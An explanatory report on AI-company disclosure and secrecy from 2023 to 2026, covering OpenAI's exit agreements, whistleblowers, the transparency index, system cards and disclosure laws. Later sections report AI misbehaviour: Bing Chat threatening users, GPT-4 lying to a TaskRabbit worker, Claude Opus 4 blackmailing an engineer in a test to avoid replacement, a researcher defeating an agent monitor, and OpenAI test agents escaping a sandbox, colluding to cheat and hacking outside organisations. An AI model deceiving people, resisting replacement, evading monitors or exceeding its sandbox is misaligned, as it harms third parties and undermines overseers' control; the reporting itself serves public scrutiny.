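Since the directors wouldn't say what Altman had hidden, other people guessed. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Some people at the company connected the letter with a project called Q*, whose model could apparently solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Verge soon quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the board had never received such a letter.

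Fortune reported that Toner later said the board had removed Altman for dishonesty, not because a technical advance had frightened the directors. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a couple of days during the crisis, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

The project did exist. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", and in July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed Q* "Strawberry". In September the company released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and the press identified it as the product of that project. OpenAI had therefore kept an unreleased product confidential for at least ten months, as most companies would. o1 was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, which may explain why researchers were excited, but it did not threaten humanity. The only evidence for the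 letter is still what unnamed people told Reuters.

### How the exit agreement worked

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, left the company. Leike announced his departure with the words "I resigned" and explained days later that he was worried about the company's commitment to safety. Other former employees said almost nothing. The journalist Kelsey Piper found a reason for their silence. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported on 17 May that the paperwork OpenAI gave departing employees barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives.

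The agreement worked because of how OpenAI paid its staff. Many earned more in equity, a stake in the company's future profits, than in salary. Equity "vests" over time, and an employee normally owns it permanently once it has vested. But OpenAI was a private company, so employees couldn't sell their equity on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranged.

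When people joined OpenAI, they signed paperwork that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving, or lose their vested equity. Few thought much about this, because a general release is usually just a promise not to sue.

When they left, the release turned out to be much broader. Anyone who signed it promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", according to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post. The promise had no end date. Anyone who broke it could have to pay for all the damage OpenAI suffered, with no upper limit.

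The signer also had to keep the terms secret, so a former employee who told a journalist "I can't criticise OpenAI because I signed an agreement" would have broken the agreement. This secrecy is the hardest part to defend, because a company can protect its source code and customer lists while letting people know that former employees have promised not to criticise it.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to decide whether to sign. Piper's second article, which Vox published on 22 May, describes two cases in which the documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI needed the signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer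 told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

After one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still have owned his stake but might have had no way to sell it. This matters for judging OpenAI's later statements, because a company that excludes someone from every sale can still truthfully say that it has never taken away his equity.

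### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

Daniel Kokotajlo worked in OpenAI's governance division and left in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He didn't sign the exit agreement OpenAI offered him. According to the New York Times, his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned.

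OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's equity. Kokotajlo couldn't have relied on that in April, because people who had signed weren't allowed to discuss the terms and the company was telling those who hesitated that they might lose their money. If he had thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI would carry out the threat (an invented figure), his expected loss from refusing to sign would have been $340,000. Most people would take a risk of that size seriously, so the threat could keep them quiet even if OpenAI never meant to act on it.

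By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI in public, but the usual confidentiality rules still applied to what he had learned at work. He soon called the company reckless, but he couldn't publish internal test results to prove it.

### The apology and the signatures

OpenAI didn't answer Piper before her first article came out. Afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources at the company thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

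Altman apologised on 18 May. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

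Vox then obtained documents that the executives had signed. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held OpenAI's equity. Under those papers, a former employee who didn't sign a release within 60 days lost vested equity, and OpenAI could decide who took part in share sales. Kwon had signed a letter that plainly told a departing employee about the 60-day rule. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked whether the signatures contradicted Altman's statement.

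The documents show that Altman had approved the threat. Gizmodo took them to suggest that he had also known about it, but they don't prove that, because a chief executive signs many long documents drafted by lawyers and he may not have read this one. Kwon's position is more awkward, since he was a lawyer and had signed a letter containing the threat. It's also hard to believe that nobody senior noticed a policy that the personnel department was repeatedly enforcing against departing colleagues.

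Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov was referring to a company meeting where Altman had denied knowing about the clause, Futurism reported. Markov had since joined Anthropic, a rival, but he also had a large part of his savings in OpenAI equity and stood to lose money if Musk won. He witnessed what Altman told staff, but he seems to have inferred what Altman knew from the same signatures as everyone else. OpenAI didn't comment directly on the accusation. The judge refused to accept the brief that the declaration supported, because the brief's factual claims didn't help with the legal questions before her.

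On 22 May, OpenAI told Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from those they had already signed, unless the company had made the same promise in return. It said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". This was a much better remedy than Altman's first offer, which would have required worried former employees to contact him themselves.

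Some of the emails that followed released people from the clause, while others said only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, who led research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so she wasn't sure what effect an email would have. OpenAI had also not promised to let critics take part in share sales. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect this to change.

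### How many people stayed quiet?

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a count because it includes former employees who never received the agreement or refused to sign it, though the list it is based on is also incomplete. By the beginning of June, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them from the agreement.

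The post borrowed its title from the "warrant canary", a telecoms company's notice that it has received no secret government demand for customer data. If the notice disappears, customers can guess that a demand has arrived. Likewise, former OpenAI employees who were free to speak could say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative. But even this might not work, according to one person who had worked there in 2017. OpenAI had released him from his promise not to criticise it, but he thought he was still forbidden to mention that the promise had existed, so he wrote to the personnel department for permission before he told anyone.

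Some of the former staff on the list were now testing AI models or advising governments, so the agreements could have affected official judgements of OpenAI's safety. One reader who replied to the post doubted that they had, because safety officials usually avoid attacking particular companies anyway, so as not to look partisan. That is probably true most of the time, but an official who finds something alarming shouldn't have a private reason to keep quiet about it, especially one his employer doesn't know about.

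Barnes had signed the agreement, and her account suggests that it silenced people less than Piper's articles imply. She had assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and the risk of losing money never affected what she decided to say. She later got legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. American labour regulators had ruled against similar terms in severance agreements in 2023, but their ruling was based on workers' right to organise and doesn't cover managers.

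Barnes thought that researchers, including herself, held back criticism of AI companies. She attributed this mainly to ordinary confidentiality agreements, which cover anything a person observed at work, and to the companies' informal power. A company that dislikes a critic can stop collaborating with her or make life harder for her friends who still work there. Barnes also held back because she wanted people to see her as a neutral expert. Removing OpenAI's non-disparagement clause would not eliminate any of these reasons.

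She can't speak for the others, though, because she had sold her equity by 2024 and had never realised that OpenAI could threaten it. The agreement must have looked different to an employee who had most of their savings in the company and seven days to find a lawyer.

The agreements were suppression in the usual sense of the word, since their only purpose was to stop people from criticising OpenAI. They covered all criticism, including warnings about human extinction, but no document published so far shows that OpenAI wrote them with AI risk in mind. Lawyers who draft exit agreements tend to ask for as much as they can get. Still, OpenAI said it was building a technology that might endanger everyone, and it had told its best-informed potential critics that they could lose a lot of money if they spoke up.

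### Anthropic's agreements

In June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar agreements. He said he was confident of this from private information, and that the agreements included a promise not to reveal their existence. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened anyone's vested equity. Several current and former employees replied that they had signed no such agreement, which is consistent with his claim because he had said only that it happened to some people.

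He was right. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered in July that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them on 1 June. McCandlish wrote that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone raising a safety concern. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, then confirmed that he had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement.

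Severance makes a considerable difference, because an employee can turn down extra money for keeping quiet and be no worse off, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned. Employers also have an understandable reason to offer such deals, since someone they have just dismissed may describe the dismissal unfairly. But neither point explains why Anthropic's agreements had to be secret. McCandlish said that some of them had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them, which understates the restriction if Nanda read his agreement correctly. Anthropic began its review two weeks after Piper's first article and announced it only after Habryka's accusation, so it probably acted partly because of what had happened to OpenAI.

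### The "right to warn"

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Nanda signed by name, but six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, including all four current employees. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the letter.

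It began from a gap in the law. American whistleblower protections mostly cover people who report illegal acts, but no law forbade most of the things that worried the signatories. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous might have no crime to report. The letter therefore asked companies to commit themselves to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
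2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former employees discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first principle two weeks earlier. Its spokeswoman responded to the letter that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. OpenAI also had a hotline for anonymous concerns, but a company hotline doesn't meet the second principle if employees can't use it to reach anyone outside.

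Companies have the most reason to refuse the fourth principle. Employees might decide too quickly that the other channels had failed, or publish details that helped an attacker, though they could usually leave those details out. The letter said that employees should first use an adequate internal process if one existed, but it didn't specify who would judge whether a process was adequate.

Technology journalist Casey Newton thought the letter was too vague. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), he complained that such letters never connect general alarm to particular products or decisions. Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

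Newton acknowledged that the signatories might have been vague because their contracts forbade them to say more. That is a fair explanation, but they might also have had nothing more to say, and a reader of the letter can't tell which is true. An independent body with access to confidential evidence could, which is a good argument for the second principle even for someone who doubts that the signatories had found anything terrible.

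The one specific complaint gained support after Newton wrote. Later that month, according to the New York Times, Microsoft withdrew its denial and acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had reviewed it. This was a breach of procedure in a small test, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. But an insider knew about the breach, and Microsoft had first told the press that the claim was false.

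### The complaint to the securities regulator

On 13 July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI over the agreements. Senator Chuck Grassley's office had given the newspaper the whistleblowers' letter to the head of the SEC.

The whistleblowers said OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said employees had to give up any right to SEC rewards for useful tips, and that the ban on criticism made no exception for reports of securities violations. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing such reports. A contract can break that rule even if no employee had anything to report, so the complaint didn't depend on whether OpenAI had hidden a danger.

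OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The policy doesn't settle whether an employee would have believed she could report a concern if her contract forbade it. The complaint remained an accusation by people whose names weren't public, but unlike the open letter, it concerned the wording of documents that an investigator could demand and read. The complaint also gave senators a practical example when they proposed laws to protect AI whistleblowers.

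### Suchir Balaji

Suchir Balaji, who had helped gather the training data for OpenAI's models, left the company in August 2024 after nearly four years. In October he told the New York Times that OpenAI had broken copyright law by training ChatGPT on other people's work, and he published an essay arguing that "fair use", the American copyright exception OpenAI relied on, did not apply. OpenAI replied that fair use protected its use of publicly available data.

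On 26 November police found him dead in his San Francisco flat. He was 26. The city's medical examiner ruled that he had taken his own life, and the police found no evidence of foul play. The full report on his death, released in February 2025, came to the same conclusion. Officials noted that the door had been locked from the inside.

His parents do not accept this. They say he was in good spirits and had plans, and they believe someone killed him because of what he knew about OpenAI. They hired a private pathologist and an investigator, who questioned some of the physical findings, and they sued the city for its records. Musk and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson have repeated the claim that it was murder. Altman told Carlson in 2025 that it looked to him like a suicide.

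A national newspaper had published Balaji's main argument a month before he died, which is a problem for the theory that somebody killed him to silence him. He might have added to it as a witness. Eight days before his death, lawyers for the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, had named him in court as someone likely to have relevant documents. That would give people who wanted to protect OpenAI a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted on it, and the officials who examined the scene and the body found no sign of a killing. His accusation was about who owns the text that trains AI models, and he had not claimed to know of a concealed danger in the models themselves.

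## What AI companies publish about their models, 2023 to 2026

Most of what the public knows about an AI model comes from the company that made it, through system cards, technical reports and blog posts. Until 2026, no American law specified what frontier developers had to include in these documents. Developers followed custom and their own promises, and what they disclosed varied widely.

### Bing Chat's threats

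Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. It was usually helpful, but some users found that it could turn angry, deceptive or threatening. After a student in Munich published its hidden instructions, it told him that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, wrote that he couldn't sleep after his conversation with it, GeekWire reported.

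*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticizes Microsoft for never publishing a report on the incident with its chatbot. The chatbot was a web app that could not directly harm anyone, but an account of what went wrong would have helped other researchers.

Microsoft offered some explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post from that week. The post said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It also said that Microsoft hadn't entirely foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", a remark that Fortune (2023) quoted. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) called the problem "conversational drift" and said that the company had limited the length of chats. It also described a good deal of testing before the launch. From late summer 2022, testers had deliberately tried to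 get harmful answers out of GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot. Microsoft also had a program play the user in simulated conversations and had GPT-4 label the harmful replies.

Microsoft said that drift produced replies that were "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone", which understates the problem, since some replies were threats. In explaining drift, the company did not say whether testers had seen this behaviour before the launch. A user had complained on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022 about a rude chatbot called "Sidney", so someone at the company could have known. Microsoft withheld a proper explanation, but this was not suppression, because users had posted the threats themselves and the company is not known to have tried to stop them.

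### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The report was almost 100 pages long but left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the makeup of the training data and the training method. OpenAI had given many such details for GPT-3 in 2020. It cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding them for GPT-4, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time.

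The same document contained a system card, which reported that in one test the model got a worker on the errands website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. OpenAI kept secret how it had built the model but published some of the problems testers had found. Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning about attackers and defenders supports that choice. Still, secrecy about methods makes safety harder to judge. If outsiders don't know what text a model was trained on, they can't tell whether it passed a test because it was capable or because the questions were in that text.

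### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched it in October 2023 with ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. Of these, 34 cover how the company builds its main model (training data, computing power, energy), 30 cover the model itself (abilities, risks, safeguards) and 36 cover what happens after release (who uses it, how the company handles misuse). Points depend on whether a company discloses the information, not on what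 it reports, so a company with high carbon emissions can score the same as one with low emissions. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it.

Wan and colleagues asked companies to write their own reports, and wrote reports themselves for six that didn't. Two members of the team scored each of the 1,300 answers separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies then had a week to respond initially, and the corrections and new disclosures that followed raised the average score by almost ten points. The team also declares its conflicts of interest, including that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI. Liang was one of the five authors whose industry ties were missing from the policy article criticised in *Pitfalls*.

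| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | – |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | – |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
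| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | – |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 | −17 |

The three companies at the top sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand to know what they are buying. Of the six companies that the team has scored every year, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025.

### Why the average fell

In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* still treated the third edition as the latest. Most of the 17-point fall has causes other than the plunge in transparency reported in the headline.

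About 11 points of the 17-point drop came from the team scoring a different set of companies. Five developers that had averaged about 63 left the index, and four that averaged less than 22 joined it. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from 55 to 49.

Mistral and Anthropic account for most of those six points. Both wrote their own reports in 2024 but left them to the index team in 2025. A company that writes its own report can reveal things that outsiders would never find, and company-written reports scored about twice as high as the others. Among the seven companies that wrote their own in both years, the average score fell only from 56 to 54. IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, while the other five lost a combined 60.

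The indicators also changed. Only nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team reworked the other 36. It deliberately made some of them harder. In 2024 a company could earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points without becoming more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) mentions the change of criteria when it gives the averages, but not in its title.

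The unchanged indicators are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. Meta had said that it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4, the model scored in 2025, it gave only the type of chip. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral's drop partly reflects a business decision, because anyone could download its main model in 2024 but not its main model in 2025.

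The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company told the Stanford team that it was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Altogether, the figures show that some large developers, especially Meta and OpenAI, disclosed less than before, but not that disclosure fell by 17 points across the industry.

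A high score also doesn't mean that a company has no dangerous secrets. The index gives the same weight to disclosing how much water was used in training as to disclosing the results of risk tests. IBM's model cost about $10 million to build, so IBM has less to lose by describing it than a company that has spent hundreds of millions.

### What companies leave out, and why

Companies publish more about what their models can do than about the risks. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, 12 published tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that good scores on ability tests help sell a model, whereas published evidence of risk can help someone sue the company. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

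For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. It said details of its training data could help people poison that data, and figures for computing power might let competitors or attackers work out how it had built the model. These risks are plausible, but companies with similar worries make different choices about what to disclose. Google and Anthropic, for example, both described how they protect their models from theft, although security is one of the most common reasons companies give for withholding information.

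Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Meta and IBM were the only large American technology companies to disclose any. Meta estimated that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases, or zero after counting its purchases of clean energy.

Local governments sometimes help to keep such figures private. In 2021, The Oregonian newspaper asked The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, how much water Google's data centres there used. The city had agreed to keep Google's information confidential, and it refused because Google considered the figure a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered the city to release the records, the city sued the newspaper, and Google paid the city's legal costs. The city gave in after about a year. The records showed that Google's water use had nearly tripled in five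 years, to more than a quarter of the city's total. This was before ChatGPT, so most of that water cooled computers running Google's older services. But residents were being asked to accept more data centres, and they needed the figure before the council made its decision in November 2021.

### Late and missing system cards

In July 2023, leading American developers promised the White House that they would publish a report with each significant new model. The promise covered only models more powerful than any then available. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, made broader promises about safety and openness. Three releases in 2025 tested whether companies would keep these promises.

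Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A Google executive said that the release was "experimental" and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April and a fuller report later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Calling the release "experimental" is a weak excuse, because the public was already using the model, which was one of the best in the world at the time. In the fuller report, Google said that the model had reached an early-warning level for skill at cyberattacks, though not the level it considers dangerous, and this information would have been useful to users in March.

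OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was "not a frontier model". This explanation fits the wording of the 2023 promise better than Google's, since OpenAI already had more capable models on sale. But it lets OpenAI decide which of its products are important enough for a card. OpenAI later put some safety scores for GPT-4.1 on a web page.

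xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and Musk called it the smartest AI in the world. It had no system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working at OpenAI, called the handling of its safety irresponsible. He worked for a competitor, but anyone could check that the card was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI and had organised the 2023 extinction statement, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He didn't give the results. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, and didn't explain the delay at the time.

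These three cases offer little evidence that companies delayed a card because of bad results. The cards the companies eventually published contained no finding alarming enough to explain the delay, and a rushed launch would have caused the same delay. However, a company that publishes its card late has still decided to release the model before outsiders can see the evidence.

### Bad news that companies volunteered

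Some companies have also published findings that made their own products look dangerous. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that described a blackmail test. The testers had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace it with a new model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new model shared its values.

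The testers had designed the situation to leave the model little choice but to blackmail someone or accept being replaced. When it had more options, it usually chose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The finding is therefore poor evidence of how Claude would behave in an ordinary office. Publishing it on the day of a product launch was still awkward. The card also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found so much scheming and deception in an early version that it advised against releasing that version, even within Anthropic.

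OpenAI has also volunteered bad news, reporting in 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Developers read the steps that such a model writes out for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. If the steps become less informative, developers lose one of their better safeguards, so a company determined to reassure people would have left this finding out.

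In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. But only OpenAI could have produced the estimate, and researchers had been asking for this kind of data for years. Two months earlier, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company.

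These examples show that companies publish some damaging findings about their models. They may leave out others, because each company chooses which tests to run and which results to include. A company may also find it easier to publish a test in which its model blackmails a fictional engineer than a count of customers harmed, because real customers could sue.

### Models that the public never sees

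A developer's staff may use a model for months before the company releases it with a system card. During this internal deployment, no customers can notice odd behaviour, outside researchers can't test the model unless the company invites them, and the public may not know the model exists.

A model used inside a company can pose greater risks than a public product, because companies use their best models to write code, produce training data and help with research on the next model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that a model with bad aims, or one that an attacker had tampered with, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. A chatbot's bad answer to a customer does not normally affect the company's later models in this way.

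Companies have published a few details about how they use their own models internally. Anthropic reported that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development, after 24 hours of safety testing. It also said that staff thought the model had made them four times as productive on average. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. But there is no common standard for what companies should include, so readers can't compare one company's internal use with another's.

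Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures about models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Their definition of internal deployment is wider than the usual one, because it includes models that the public can also use, provided that staff are using them for sensitive work such as AI research. A company might report, for example, whether its models typically work unsupervised for minutes or for days, or roughly how many employees can use them. The researchers think four questions should come first because the answers would be useful and fairly cheap to give:

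1. What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What share of the changes to the system that trains its main models does a human expert review, and how?

The fourth question is probably the most informative, because its answer is a number that would fall as AI took over more of the work. It may also be the one companies least want to answer, because a low number would worry regulators and show competitors how far the company had automated its research.

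Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, and giving sensitive details to regulators or outside evaluators in confidence. They admit that a duty to publish could discourage companies from looking for problems, and that outsiders can't easily check such reports. But they argue that companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would remain on record. That seems optimistic, because a false statement is risky only if someone later discovers the truth, and few people outside the company could.

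Their example of outside checking is more persuasive. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. He found several weaknesses that Anthropic didn't know about and so couldn't have listed in a report.

### What the law makes public

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which is largely similar, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. All three laws require more disclosure to officials than to the public.

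| Rules | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework that covers internal use | Quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A summary of the training data | A detailed report on each of the riskiest models, including how the company uses it internally |

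Each set of rules also makes companies report serious incidents to officials.

The safety framework describes how a company plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It doesn't contain test results, but under SB 53 the largest developers must summarise those in the report they publish with a new model. A company that released a model on the scale of Grok 4 in California today and waited six weeks to publish anything would probably be breaking the law. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

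SB 53 has two large gaps. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the law wouldn't cover OpenAI's figures on suicidal users. It also defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, which stops a company from simply declaring that a model isn't a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But only IBM and Writer disclosed their computing power in the 2025 index, so outsiders usually can't check which models the law covers.

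The European rules give the public even less information. Wan and colleagues write that the AI Act doesn't require much public disclosure from model developers, and that the Code can only encourage companies to consider publishing what they tell the authorities. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code. The main exception is the summary of training data, which the Act requires even from companies that have rejected the Code, as Meta has. Companies have been most secretive about training data, and Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to raise scores in future editions of the index.

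SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. The first prominent accusation of a breach came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had classed the model as a "High" cybersecurity risk. According to the group, OpenAI's framework required protections against a model at that level acting contrary to its developers' wishes, and OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

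OpenAI denied any breach. It said that the extra protections applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no good evidence this one could. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project made its case by comparing two public documents, the framework and the model's system card. OpenAI's summaries of internal risks go to California's emergency services office in confidence, so the group could not have checked them in the same way.

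## The agent incidents of 2026 and when the public learned of them

In 2026 several AI companies admitted that their agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, had entered other organisations' computer systems. Outsiders may never hear of an incident inside a company unless the company or a victim discloses it, whereas anyone can see on launch day that a model has no system card. These cases are a fairer test of candour than most of the earlier disputes, because an intrusion has a date and a victim who can report it first.

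### Seven cases

Over about two and a half days in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had removed the agents' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack, but intended them to stay in an isolated test environment. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents collaborated on a message board to try to cheat on the test, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

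In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki, an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, as MacDonald (2026) noted in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Later that month, the public learned that the agents had got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and had probed the websites of US government agencies for a way in. They may not have got into the US websites.

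Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has made a similar admission, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), and a case at Google involved three companies.

| Case | Event | Company knew | Victims or officials told | Public learned | Made public by |
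|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July, by its own account | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| German-language wiki (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown, reportedly weeks before the public | Unknown | About 4 September | Reuters |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August, day unknown | 10 September | By 23 September | Unknown |
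| US government websites (OpenAI) | Summer, dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 16 November | Meta |
| Three companies (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

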